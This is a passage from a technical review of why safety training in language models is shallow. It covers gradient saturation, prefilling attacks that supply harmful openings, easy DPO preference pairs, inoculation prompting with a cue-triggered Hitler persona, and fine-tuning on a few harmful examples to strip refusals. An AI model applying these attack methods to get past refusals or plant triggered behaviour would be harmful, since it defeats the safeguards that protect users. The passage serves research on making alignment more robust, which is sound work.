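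Training may still never teach the model to break off after "Sure". Let p be the probability of "Sure" and q the probability of breaking off after it. Without the KL penalty, expected harm is p(1 − q). The size of its slope is p(1 − p)(1 − q) with respect to the first-token margin and p·q(1 − q) with respect to the log-odds of breaking off. If the two choices have separate parameters and the same learning rate, the log-odds of breaking off rise by only q/(1 − p) for each unit of first-token margin. Suppose q starts at 1%. By the time training has cut p from 40% to 0.1%, the first-token margin has risen by 6.5 and the log-odds of breaking off by 0.07, which raises q to only about 1.1%.

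Recovery gets little training signal because the model seldom breaks off after a harmful opening and because training makes harmful openings rare. The second cause resembles saturation, since success at the first token removes the signal for the second. But a loss that saturates later would barely help, because it would speed up learning at both tokens by the same factor. Even at a first-token margin of 20, the chance of recovery would be only about 1.25%.

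Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a similar result for whole prompts. As the standard deviation of a prompt's reward goes to zero, so does its expected gradient. Adam does not solve the problem, but a short phase of SFT before reinforcement learning helped. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after SFT on 1% of the inputs reached 96% of the reward it reached after SFT on all of them. These were ordinary text-generation tasks, but the result suggests that a few written examples of breaking off could produce the variation in reward that reinforcement learning needs.

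### A penalty for failing to recover

Young's remedy adds a penalty at every position t. The developer chooses a set of recovery tokens, such as those that begin "I cannot", and supplies harmful openings from outside the model. After each opening, the penalty is the probability that the next token is not a recovery token, multiplied by μγ^(t−1). The constant μ sets the overall strength, and γ is at most 1, with values below 1 making the penalty weaker at later positions.

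Beyond the harm horizon, the best solution has a simple form:

log-odds of recovery = base model's log-odds + μγ^(t−1).

The penalty thus raises the log-odds by a fixed amount, whatever the starting probability. A shift of 5 raises a recovery probability of 1% to 60%, but raises a probability of one in a million to only about 0.015%. Young calculates that reaching even odds from one in a million needs a shift of about 13.8. If γ is 0.95, a shift of 5 at the first token shrinks to 0.4 at the fiftieth.

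The shift is fixed only if each supplied opening is as common in the model's own responses as in the supplied set. Young notes that the KL term averages over the model's own responses, while the penalty averages over the supplied openings. An opening that is 100 times as common in the supplied set as in the model's responses therefore gets a shift 100 times as large. This strengthens recovery most after openings the model rarely produces.

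Young presents the penalty as a theoretical basis for the training examples that Qi and colleagues built, in which a refusal follows up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The two methods supply similar contexts but use different losses. Young's penalty, like the expected reward in reinforcement learning, produces only a small gradient when success is rare. When recovery has a probability of 1%, cross-entropy on a recovery token produces a gradient about a hundred times as large, so the choice of loss matters a great deal once the training data contains harmful openings.

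### Written refusals and preference pairs

Young's theorem does not apply to SFT, because SFT has no harm function and does not use the model's own samples. Qi and colleagues quote a 325-token refusal, and SFT on such a response would give a training signal at every token the model failed to predict.

But all of those tokens after the first few follow a refusing opening, so the later positions get a gradient only in that context. For SFT, then, the signal is missing because the training data has no responses that begin to comply and then refuse.

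DPO also trains on fixed responses, but its pairs include harmful ones. It lowers the probability of each token in the harmful answer given the harmful tokens before it, the same situation a prefilling attack creates. Young includes DPO among the standard objectives, and with ideal data it has the same best solution as RLHF, but its updates can be nonzero beyond the harm horizon.

For both SFT and DPO, Lyu and colleagues formalize their argument that late tokens are already predictable. They assume that the base model has "autoregressive consistency", meaning that after some position in a training response, it gives each next token a probability above 1 − ε, for a small ε. Under this assumption, they prove that each late token's gradient is at most of order √ε, whether the response is a refusal or a harmful answer. Early tokens dominate the first update, and late tokens remain predictable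 enough that early tokens dominate later updates too.

The assumption is too strong for exact tokens. Lyu and colleagues measured average probabilities of around 0.5 for late tokens in two Llama base models. At that probability, the cross-entropy weight is 0.5, half its maximum, and their bound exceeds any possible gradient. They say the measurement supports a "soft" version of the assumption.

The claim is more plausible if it concerns a response's meaning rather than its exact wording. Once a refusal has begun, a base model may be almost certain to continue refusing, even if it assigns probability to many different next words. The gradient on later refusal tokens would then mostly adjust wording. Qi and colleagues found that starting the response with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the Llama-2-7B base model's rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%.

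Another weakness of the theorem for many training steps is that it assumes training succeeds on the early tokens even though it limits the total distance the weights may travel. If early logits are no more sensitive to the weights than late ones, a limit strict enough to guarantee that late probabilities stay within 0.01 of the base model's lets an early token's probability change by at most about 0.07. That is far too little to turn a model that usually complies into one that usually refuses. Late tokens may still stay close to the base model in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

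For refusal tokens, this account amounts to saturation in which pretraining has already done the learning.

For harmful tokens in DPO, the gradient can be small even when the model is wrong. If a harmful token has a probability of 99%, the slope of its log-probability with respect to its logit is only 0.01, so DPO barely lowers that probability. A loss of −ln(1 − P), where P is the harmful token's probability, has a slope of 0.99 at the same point. The shape of the loss can therefore hinder training on a confident harmful continuation even though the loss hasn't saturated.

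### Does autoregressive training itself weaken late gradients?

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that SFT, RLHF and DPO all give late positions weaker gradients because all three train a model that writes one token after another. They measure the signal at position t by the size of the gradient of that token's log-probability, and they expect it to shrink at later positions for two reasons. Later tokens depend on a longer context, which they say dilutes the gradient. Early tokens also influence every later prediction, so parameters that affect early positions collect gradients from many terms of the loss.

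Neither reason is convincing for a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. A transformer passes every token through the same layers with the same weights, so the loss on a late token affects those weights as directly as the loss on an early one. The second reason describes where gradients flow, but Bach and colleagues' measure assigns each gradient to the token whose loss produced it, so a gradient that flows from a late token's loss back to an early position still counts toward the late token. If this kind of training gave late positions too little signal in general, pretrained models should predict them poorly, but Lyu and colleagues found that base models predict the later tokens of a response better than the first few.

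Bach and colleagues support their account by measuring the finished models rather than gradients. They count "base-favored tokens", which are more likely under the base model than under the aligned one. In harmful contexts, the count falls from 45 in the first three positions to 35 from about the fifteenth on. But each model's probabilities add up to 1, so any change to them leaves some tokens more likely under the base model. The count could therefore reflect either incomplete safety training or an ordinary change in style, and most of the tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words.

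Qi and colleagues measured gradients at each token position while fine-tuning an aligned model on harmful answers. The gradients were largest at the first few tokens, where the loss was also highest. This fits the simpler explanation that tokens the model already predicts well produce little gradient.

| | Young | Lyu and colleagues | Bach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Expected harm with a KL penalty | SFT and DPO | SFT, RLHF and DPO |
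| Training responses | The model's own | Written refusals, plus harmful answers in DPO | Responses from a dataset |
| Main assumptions | Fixed prompt and harm function; early tokens settle harm | Predictable late tokens; weights move only a short distance | Longer contexts dilute gradients |
| Why late tokens get little signal | They do not change the harm | The base model already predicts them | They depend on more context and influence fewer predictions |

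The first two accounts can both be true of the same model. Young's bound on the gradient multiplies the harm information by a measure of how strongly the token probabilities respond to changes in the weights. That response is weak when the model is nearly certain of the next token, the case Lyu and colleagues study.

### What shared weights carry to later positions

Training can change a model's behavior even at positions where the gradient is zero, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. Young extends the theory to shared weights and predicts that behavior at late positions will drift from the base model without getting any better at recovering from a harmful opening. The proof shows only that this drift is uncorrelated with harm, which is automatically true beyond the harm horizon because expected harm is constant there. The proof does not rule out that learning to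 refuse at the first token also makes refusal more likely later.

*ShallowDefend* comes close to testing Young's theory directly. The model decides whether to comply or refuse before it replies. In one version, the reward depends only on whether the decision is correct and whether some reply follows, not on what the reply says. As the theory predicts, the effect of training fades after the decision. But when the researchers replaced the decision with "comply", the trained models still gave much safer replies than the untrained ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the replies were about as safe as when the model made its own decision. Training had therefore changed behavior beyond the point where the reward was settled.

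Results from Bach and colleagues' decoding method also suggest that the aligned model learned some safety behavior at late positions. The method exaggerates the differences between the aligned and base models at each token, and it sharply reduced harmful replies after a four-token harmful opening. Exaggerating those differences should not have helped if they had nothing to do with refusing. But four tokens may fall within the harm horizon, so this is weaker evidence than the forced decisions in *ShallowDefend*.

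### A prediction that separates the explanations

A developer could test the two explanations by training two models on the same ordinary refusals, one with cross-entropy and one with a loss that keeps increasing the margin even when it is already large. The developer would then measure each model's margin for refusing at the first token of a response to a rare harmful request, and its probability of recovering after a harmful opening.

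Under both explanations, the new loss can increase the first-token margin. If small margins are also why prefilling attacks succeed, recovery should improve too. If the position of the signal is the cause, recovery should stay near the base model's level, apart from any gains that carry over through shared weights. In the reverse experiment, the developer would keep cross-entropy and replace some of the refusals with ones that follow a harmful opening. The position account predicts a large gain in recovery even though the loss saturates just as early as before.

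The reverse experiment supplies both a training signal and a missing context, so it cannot distinguish between the position account and poor data coverage. The position account also cannot explain why a model complies with a rare request from the first token, where the signal is strongest. Saturation, poor coverage or reliance on superficial cues would have to explain that failure.

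## Controlled experiments: when an easy cue brings the loss to zero

Researchers test for gradient starvation by adding an easy cue to the training data, or by limiting how far such a cue can lower the loss, and then checking what else the model has learned. They did this first with image classifiers and later with language models.

### Image classifiers that rely on one cue

Tachet des Combes and colleagues trained a network to tell cats from dogs after brightening every dog picture and darkening every cat picture. The network classified new pictures with the same alteration perfectly. On unaltered pictures its accuracy was 43.2%, worse than guessing, although whiskers and other distinguishing details had been visible throughout training. The network clearly relied on brightness, but a fading gradient may not have been the reason. The training data contained no pictures of ordinary brightness,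 which could also explain the failure.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, came closer to isolating the effect of the loss. They trained a small network with cross-entropy on the standard two-moons test, in which points in a plane form two interlocking crescents. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them and the horizontal coordinate alone was enough to bring the training loss close to zero. The network no longer used the vertical coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to some of the points. Longer training, a different optimizer and several common forms of regularization all failed to restore the curved boundary.

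Pezeshki and colleagues also proved a theorem about very wide networks, whose output is approximately a linear function of their weights. It covers data with two classes and two features that overlap slightly in the training examples, and networks trained with cross-entropy loss and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). If the stronger feature becomes stronger, the trained network responds less to the weaker one. This holds after training has fully converged, so more training would not fix it.

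Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the logits. For two classes, the loss on an example with margin m becomes

ln(1 + e^−m) + (λ/2)·m²,

where the first term is the logistic loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls the margin back with a force of λm. With λ = 0.01, this pull balances the push of the logistic loss at a margin of about 3.4, or 97% confidence. If the easy feature carries an example past that point, the example pushes the feature back down, which leaves room for other features to grow.

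| Test | Cross-entropy accuracy | Spectral decoupling accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, images with adversarial changes | 30.1% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-100, images with adversarial changes | 14.3% | 24.9% |
| Colored MNIST, color cue reversed | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| CelebA, rarest group | 40.35% | 83.24% |
| CelebA, average | 94.61% | 91.64% |

These gains are large, but each has a possible explanation other than starvation.

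CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, both losses gave about 93% accuracy. The researchers found the adversarial changes by following the network's gradients. A penalty on logits can disrupt that search without making the network more robust, so a stronger attack might narrow the gap.

In Colored MNIST, a network must tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The color matches the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so a network that uses only the digit's shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. Color predicts the training labels better than shape does, so any loss that rewards accuracy would favor it. The network trained with spectral decoupling still learned color. On images with the digit removed, it and the network trained with cross-entropy both followed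 the color and had 9.4% accuracy, but only the cross-entropy network made its predictions with complete confidence. With spectral decoupling, shape could therefore outweigh color when both were present. Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned every method on the test condition, as is usual for this task, and that developers generally cannot do so.

CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the network must tell blond hair from dark. Blond men are the rarest group, with 1,387 of about 162,000 training images, or 0.85%. The researchers used a variant that pulls the logits toward a target other than zero, and tuned the target and the strength of the pull separately for each hair color. A separate target for blond hair can make the network call more faces blond, which would improve accuracy on blond men even if the network had learned nothing new about hair.

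### Why limiting the margin helps

The success of spectral decoupling is hard to explain with the simplest version of the saturation hypothesis, in which features go unlearned only because the loss stops increasing the margin too soon. Spectral decoupling stops increasing the margin at a modest value and reduces it if it goes higher, while cross-entropy never fully stops increasing it. On that hypothesis, spectral decoupling should make the problem worse.

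In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) confirmed that the method works but gave a different reason. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with one feature that always matched the label, a cue ten times as large that matched the label 90% of the time, and 298 dimensions of random noise. After 50,000 passes, the classifier got every training example right and the loss was around a billionth. When the researchers reversed the cue in the test data, accuracy was below 40%.

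This result weakens the argument that saturation protects rare examples because it shifts the gradient toward them. The gradient did shift toward the examples on which the cue was wrong, but the classifier got them right by memorizing their noise. Puli and colleagues prove that, when the cue is large enough and the exceptions are few, the maximum-margin solution relies more on the cue than on the perfect feature. Training with logistic loss moves toward that solution in the long run, so neither more training nor more weight on hard examples would help here.

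Puli and colleagues propose aiming for equal margins instead. The perfect feature can give every example the same margin, but the cue cannot because it is wrong on some examples. They prove that if this problem has more examples than dimensions, a classifier with equal margins must use the perfect feature alone. Spectral decoupling and three other losses they tested encourage equal margins, because each loss starts to rise once the margin passes some value. Spectral decoupling solves this linear problem even though the assumptions behind Pezeshki and colleagues' theory do not hold there, which favors the equal-margin explanation.

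Puli and colleagues also found smaller gains on CelebA, mostly because their cross-entropy baseline was better. When they tuned with knowledge of the groups, the baseline reached 72.8% accuracy on the worst group and spectral decoupling reached 81.4%. Changing only the learning rate and weight decay moved the baseline by more than 20 points. When they tuned without that knowledge, the baseline reached 57.5% and spectral decoupling 70.3%. Gains on two other datasets were between 7 and 10 points. One of these, CivilComments, is the closest of the three to a safety task because it involves classifying online comments as toxic or not.

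The method can also be hard to use. In *Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021), the simple version did not help on images with a planted dominant feature. A variant with extra settings raised accuracy by 8.5 points over weight decay, but only after extensive tuning.

Limiting the margin works only if the training data includes examples where the cue fails. If a cue identifies every training example equally well, it can give them all the target margin by itself, and the penalty does not push the model to learn anything else. The altered cats and dogs are close to this case. The choice of loss therefore cannot fully make up for poor coverage in the training data.

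### Preference pairs that are too easy to tell apart

*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that common, easy tokens use up the training effort in SFT before the model learns rare, decisive ones. The argument depends on easy tokens producing much larger gradients on average than hard ones. If saturation occurs, easy tokens should produce smaller gradients than hard ones once the model has learned them, although they may dominate early in training because there are so many of them.

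The experiment closest to a test of starvation in safety training uses DPO. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) first trained six open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with SFT on general and safety data. They then ran DPO on the same 10,000 safety prompts, varying the source of the response pairs. In one version, GPT-4o wrote the preferred response, and the model's own response was the rejected one. In another, the model wrote several responses, and a reward model picked the best as the preferred response and the worst as the rejected one.

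With the GPT-4o pairs, the loss fell almost to zero within a few steps and stayed there. The gradient weight is also close to zero at such a low loss, so the rest of the three passes through the data could barely change the model. With pairs of the model's own responses, the loss stayed higher and fell slowly.

Wang and colleagues then gave each model 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used test set. GPT-4o graded the responses from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a grade of 5 counted toward the attack success rate (ASR).

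| Model | ASR: GPT-4o against own response | ASR: human-labeled pairs | ASR: best and worst from 11 models | ASR: best and worst of own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53% | 22% | 25% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 27% | 30% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 30% | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 52% | 25% | 5% | 3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 66% | 35% | 30% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 41% | 39% | 29% |

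Pairs of the model's own responses gave the lowest ASR in all six models, and they also did best when the researchers repeated the experiment with prompts from another safety dataset. The source of the pairs made almost no difference to scores on general benchmarks. With 100 requests, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, so the difference between the GPT-4o pairs and the own-response pairs is far too large to be chance, but some differences between the other columns could be.

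The ranking also depends on how one measures safety. Wang and colleagues report a second attack success rate, which counts every response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. On that measure, training on pairs drawn from 11 models did at least as well as training on the model's own responses in every case. Models trained on their own responses often withheld harmful help but didn't use a stock refusal phrase.

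AdvBench consists mostly of direct requests of familiar kinds. The experiment therefore shows how safety training can fail on ordinary harmful requests, but it provides little evidence about rare or disguised ones.

Wang and colleagues measured how easy the pairs were to tell apart by training a linear classifier to separate preferred from rejected responses. It separated the GPT-4o pairs almost perfectly, but its scores for preferred and rejected responses overlapped on the own-response pairs. Across models and datasets, the attack success rate was high when the classifier's loss was very low, fell to its lowest values at moderate loss, and rose again at high loss. Pairs that are very hard to tell apart may differ little in safety or carry inconsistent labels, so a high training loss is not enough to make a model safe.

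The researchers could not identify the cue. For one dataset with an ASR of 51%, matching the average lengths of preferred and rejected responses gave an ASR of 49%, removing formatting marks gave 60%, and keeping only pairs with equal relevance to the prompt gave 53%. None of these was clearly different from the original. DPO adds up small differences in probability over a whole response, so many slight habits of style can together produce a large margin, and removing one would leave the rest.

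### Other differences between the pairs

The early end to learning went together with weak safety, but Wang and colleagues' datasets also differed in other ways.

One difference between the datasets is how the winning response was chosen. In three of the seven, the model's own response always lost to one from GPT-4o, a larger model or the original dataset, so DPO made the model's own response less likely even if it was a good refusal. The average attack success rates for these three were between 54% and 57%. In the other four, a person or a reward model compared the responses, and the averages were between 14% and 28%. Poor labels could therefore explain much of the damage without saturation.

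Comparing these models with their versions before DPO would help separate these explanations. If starvation is the explanation, DPO on easy pairs should leave a model about as safe as before, whereas labels that penalize good refusals should make it less safe. Wang and colleagues' table of ASRs does not include the models after SFT alone.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset, and its safety score fell below that of the SFT checkpoint. They had predicted a change in refusals by comparing the internal features that preferred and rejected responses activate. Their predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how features changed overall, but only 58% when they tied each change to a particular kind of prompt. They suggest that many of these kinds of prompt, at around 0.1% of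 the data, are too rare to change the model noticeably. This is some evidence that preference training does little for rare behaviors, though it does not show that a fading loss is responsible.

The preferred responses also differed in how likely the model was to write them. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) kept DPO fixed and varied only whether the responses came from the model being trained. Using the model's own responses helped mainly on tasks with right and wrong answers, such as mathematics, and made little difference on open-ended ones. Unfamiliar responses may therefore do harm even without an easy cue, but refusal doesn't clearly resemble either kind of task.

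Wang and colleagues' data suggest that unfamiliar preferred responses are not the main problem. Training on the human-labeled pairs gave an average ASR of 26%. When the researchers kept the human-preferred responses but replaced the rejected ones with the model's own, the average rose to 57%. The preferred responses were equally unfamiliar in both cases, and perhaps not very unfamiliar, since SFT had already used the same dataset. But the replacement introduced both an easy cue and uninformative labels, so the comparison cannot show which of them raised the ASR.

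### Easy cues do not always displace the task

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted irrelevant patterns in either 10% or 90% of the training data. In one dataset, correct answers to questions about a document always contained a date. They trained Llama models of three sizes with SFT, DPO and KTO, another preference method, and compared 162 trained models. More planted data often reduced accuracy, but in mathematics accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. The preference methods did better than SFT in mathematics. SFT did better in most of the document tasks, with typical accuracies of 40% to 48%, compared with 30% to 34% for the preference methods. The models had already been through instruction training, so they may have needed to learn little about the task itself. A model that already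 refuses well might likewise keep its refusals when new data offer a shortcut.

DPO also learns some behaviors faster than others when they are equally common. Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, trained Llama-2-7B to say yes to statements that fit a given persona and no to statements that contradict it, with 500 of each. The loss fell faster for personas whose two sets of statements had more distinct internal representations. When two personas were trained together, the more distinct one improved faster. A rare behavior that is also hard to distinguish would thus be learned slowly for two reasons. Slow learning alone doesn't show starvation, though. That would require training the harder persona alone and finding that it did better without the easier one.

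Im and Li also reversed the labels and trained again. The loss fell faster for models already trained with DPO than for the base model, because DPO had moved the representations of the two sets of statements further apart. Learning a preference well can therefore make it easier to reverse with later fine-tuning, which is a reason to doubt that larger margins would protect against such an attack.

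### Traits that a prompt already explains

Cross-entropy allows a cleaner test because a prompt can make part of a response easier to predict without changing the response. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model showed both traits on other kinds of questions. They then trained another model with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" added to every example, and tested it without the instruction. This model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals.

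Only the context had changed, so the difference can't be due to the source of the responses or the position of the training signal. Tan and colleagues argue that the instruction makes Spanish less surprising and so reduces the pressure to change the model's general behavior. On this account, the loss on that trait is already partly saturated when training begins. Prompts that did not describe the trait had little effect. In another experiment, a prompt that named an invented persona worked only after they had trained the model to associate the persona with the trait. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper whose main title is also *Inoculation Prompting*, found that prompts that drew out more of an unwanted behavior before training left less of it afterward.

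These experiments are the best evidence that a language model may not learn a behavior generally if something in the context already predicts it. They did not isolate the effect perfectly, since the Spanish instruction also made GPT-4.1 learn capitals less strongly, though it did not do so in Qwen2.5-7B.

But the model may still learn the behavior and attach it to the cue. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes fine-tuning data that led models to identify as Adolf Hitler. The researchers added a training prompt that asked for the kind of response a well-known 20th-century person might have given. The trained models never identified as Hitler without that prompt, but did so 90% of the time with it and at high rates with close paraphrases. The prompt does not name Hitler, so the models must have learned the identity in training and tied it to the prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts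 Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a new prompt recovers more of a suppressed behavior when the model represents the new prompt and the training prompt more similarly, and that this similarity predicts recovery better than the wording alone.

In the same way, a model could learn to base its refusals on alarming words. If the training data included a few harmful requests without such words, or harmless requests with them, training would again push the model to learn a more general rule.

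### An experiment that would separate the causes

A DPO experiment could isolate the effect of an easy cue by starting with pairs in which the model wrote both responses and a judge picked the safer one. In one copy of the data, researchers would add the same harmless closing sentence to every preferred response. In a second copy, they would add it equally often to preferred and rejected responses, so that it doesn't indicate which response is preferred. Both copies would have the same source, labels and safety content.

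If starvation weakens safety training, the loss should fall early when the model is trained on the first copy, and the model should then have a higher ASR than when it is trained on the second. To test the effect of unfamiliar responses, the researchers would repeat the experiment with pairs in which another model wrote both responses. If unfamiliar responses weaken safety training, ASR should rise for both copies, whether or not the sentence predicts the label. To test the effect of labels, the researchers would return to the model's own responses and choose the winner of each pair at random.

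The experiment also needs two baselines. One is the model before DPO, which shows whether training on easy pairs removes safety or only fails to add it. The other is a model trained on the second copy, but stopped at the step where the loss reached zero in the run on the first copy. If its ASR matches that of the model trained on the first copy, the easy cue only ended useful learning early.

The researchers could also add the sentence to only 90% of the preferred responses in the first copy. The remaining 10% would keep a large gradient weight after the loss on the others had fallen close to zero. If the model then learned to judge safety, saturation would have helped it learn from the rare examples. If it got those examples right in training but stayed unsafe on new requests, it would have memorized them, as the linear classifier did in Puli and colleagues' experiment.

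Bhalla and colleagues planted a chosen trait, such as talking about goblins, in 5% of the data and tested ways to keep a model from learning it. One way is to correct the reward for how strongly a response shows the trait. Applying this correction to the closing sentence would stop the model from learning the sentence, and might be simpler than editing the responses, but it could also reduce how much the model learns about safety. If the correction counts the sentence as part of the DPO margin, every pair in the first copy starts with a larger margin and a smaller gradient weight.

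## Measurements of aligned models: where refusals are weak and what breaks them

Safety training gives most models a strong preference for refusing plain harmful requests. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) measured this preference at the first token of the response, as the logits of typical refusal words minus the logits of typical agreeing words. It compared base models with their aligned versions in three model families, on all 520 AdvBench requests. In every family, the aligned version had the larger gap on at least 97.5% of requests. The gap grew by an average of 5.0 in one family and by 11.4 and 11.6 in the other two. An increase of 5 multiplies the odds of a refusal word over an agreeing word by about 150, and an increase of 11.5 by about 100,000.

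These figures measure the change in margin from the base model, so a model that initially favored complying by 5 would end up undecided after a gain of 5. How the gain varies between requests could show what limits it. Cross-entropy drives all requests toward a similar final margin, so it adds most where the base model was most inclined to comply. DPO and the KL penalty in RLHF measure change from the starting model, so they add a more even amount. An average gain is consistent with both patterns. Even a loss that saturates early should also produce large margins on direct requests like those in AdvBench.

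Tests of direct requests cannot detect differences between large margins. If a model refuses all 520 AdvBench requests, with one sampled response to each, its failure rate is probably below 0.6%, which means a margin above about 5. A model with a margin of 10 would get the same score. Many models now refuse all or nearly all direct requests. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found refusal rates close to 100% on direct requests in models from several developers, but very different rates when they changed how the response began.

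### How far safety training reaches into a response

Qi and colleagues made the best-known measurement of whether alignment mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests in HEx-PHI, a test set that covers 11 kinds of harmful use. They then fed these answers to aligned Llama and Gemma models and to their base models, and measured the KL divergence between each aligned model's predictions and its base model's at each token. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

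A second experiment tested how much a refusing opening can reduce harmful responses without safety training. The researchers made base models start their responses with a few fixed words, and GPT-4 judged whether the full response was harmful.

| Opening supplied to the base model | Llama-2-7B, harmful responses | Gemma-7B, harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
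| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without a supplied opening, the aligned versions gave harmful responses 0% and 2.1% of the time. The aligned Llama model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the requests, and an aligned Gemma model began with "I am unable" on 96.7%. Learning to produce such openings would therefore account for nearly all the safety measured with direct requests. As Qi and colleagues supplied more tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned models' attack success rate rose from near zero to more than 50%. This is what one would expect if the models had learned little beyond how to begin a refusal, although it does not prove that they learned nothing else.

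Later measurements showed the same decline in newer models. Bach and colleagues measured a divergence of about 1.8 early in the response and 0.5 later on for Llama-3.1-8B. The later value is not negligible, because raising the probability of breaking off from one in a million to 5% at a given token would, by itself, produce a divergence of about 0.5. A model with a 5% chance of breaking off at every token would do so within 50 tokens more than 90% of the time.

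Refusal rates suggest that the late divergence is mostly something other than refusal, such as style. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT model to write harmful answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens, gave the first part of each answer to other models, and checked whether they refused within the next 50 tokens. After only 25 harmful tokens, refusal on AdvBench fell from about 100% to below 10% in most of the models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Refusal fell more slowly in Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, but was below 25% after 100 tokens. Training on refusals that follow a harmful opening made the failure occur later in the response but did not prevent it.

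Models that reason before they answer show a different pattern. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains a model to reason about safety, reports a divergence that stays high throughout the response on safety prompts and low on general ones. However, high divergence does not show that a model is safe. In *ShallowDefend*, a system prompt asking for an assessment and a decision was enough to make an untrained model's predictions differ from the ordinary model's throughout the response. Two versions of that prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's average rate of safe responses in multi-turn tests from 59.9% to only 60.5% and 66.3%. Much of the divergence evidently came from the new format.

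Refusal can also fail after the early tokens. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked an internal refusal score in several partially aligned reasoning models. During the reasoning, the score was as high as in strongly aligned models without reasoning, but it dropped sharply in the last steps before the answer. Disabling some attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between tokens, raised the score and cut the ASR to below 10% in poorly aligned models. These models had evidently learned to recognize the harm, but that recognition did not last until they answered.

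### What a harmful opening overrides

A harmful opening could succeed because the model only narrowly favored refusing, or because the opening creates a context in which safety training had little effect. Evidence from inside the models mostly supports the second explanation.

Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through a harmful answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. The insertion changed neither the weights nor the harmful text, so the model was still very likely to refuse when the context resembled the one in which it had learned to refuse. A small margin at the start of a response therefore cannot explain why the model continued a harmful answer without the marker. The method worked less well on weakly aligned models, such as a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but a simple classifier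 applied to the activations at the inserted marker still detected nearly all the harmful answers.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studied how starting a model's response with a short agreeable opening overrides refusal. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the opening cut refusal of AdvBench requests from 100% to 3%. The effect was weaker in larger models, with refusal falling to 24% at 7 billion parameters and 15% at 14 billion. A classifier trained on the model's activations at the end of the prompt gave equally high harm scores to requests the model complied with after the opening and requests it refused without it. The scores had to match because later tokens cannot change a transformer's activations on the prompt, but they show that a strong internal signal of harm was not enough to produce a refusal.

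Kwon then strengthened the harm signal at different points in a window covering the opening and the next 18 tokens. Strengthening it in the first half brought refusal back to 42%, about the same as strengthening it throughout. Strengthening it twice as much in the second half brought refusal back to only 6%. A correction at the first token alone restored only 9%, so the opening had its effect over several early tokens.

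The mechanism does not seem specific to safety training. Kwon also tested a base model without safety training, blocking attention from the early part of the response to the supplied opening. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, while blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. The opening influences the response largely because models tend to continue a text the way it began, as Lyu and colleagues argue.

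The strength of the refusal signal still matters somewhat. When Kwon weakened the opening so that the model refused 41 requests and complied with 29, it was more likely to refuse requests with higher harm scores. In random pairs of one refused request and one the model complied with, the refused request had the higher score between 63% and 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The saturation hypothesis depends on this relation between margins and failures, but the relation is modest, was measured on 70 requests to one model, and nearly disappears when the opening is strong.

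### Building a refusal and undoing it

Attackers who can train a model need very little data to remove its refusals. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, in batches of 64. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The largest changes were in the first few tokens, as the position account predicts.

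Saturation predicts the speed too, and it does so even when margins are large. The loss that teaches a refusal fades as the refusal margin m grows, but the loss that teaches compliance is then at its strongest. In the simple model from the theory of losses above, the weight on a harmful example is σ(m), which is close to 1 for any large m. Fine-tuning on harmful examples alone reduces the margin at the rate

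dm/dt = −σ(m),

so bringing it from m₀ down to zero takes a time of m₀ + 1 − e^(−m₀), or about m₀ + 1.

| Refusal rate | Margin | Training time to build it from zero | Training time to undo it |
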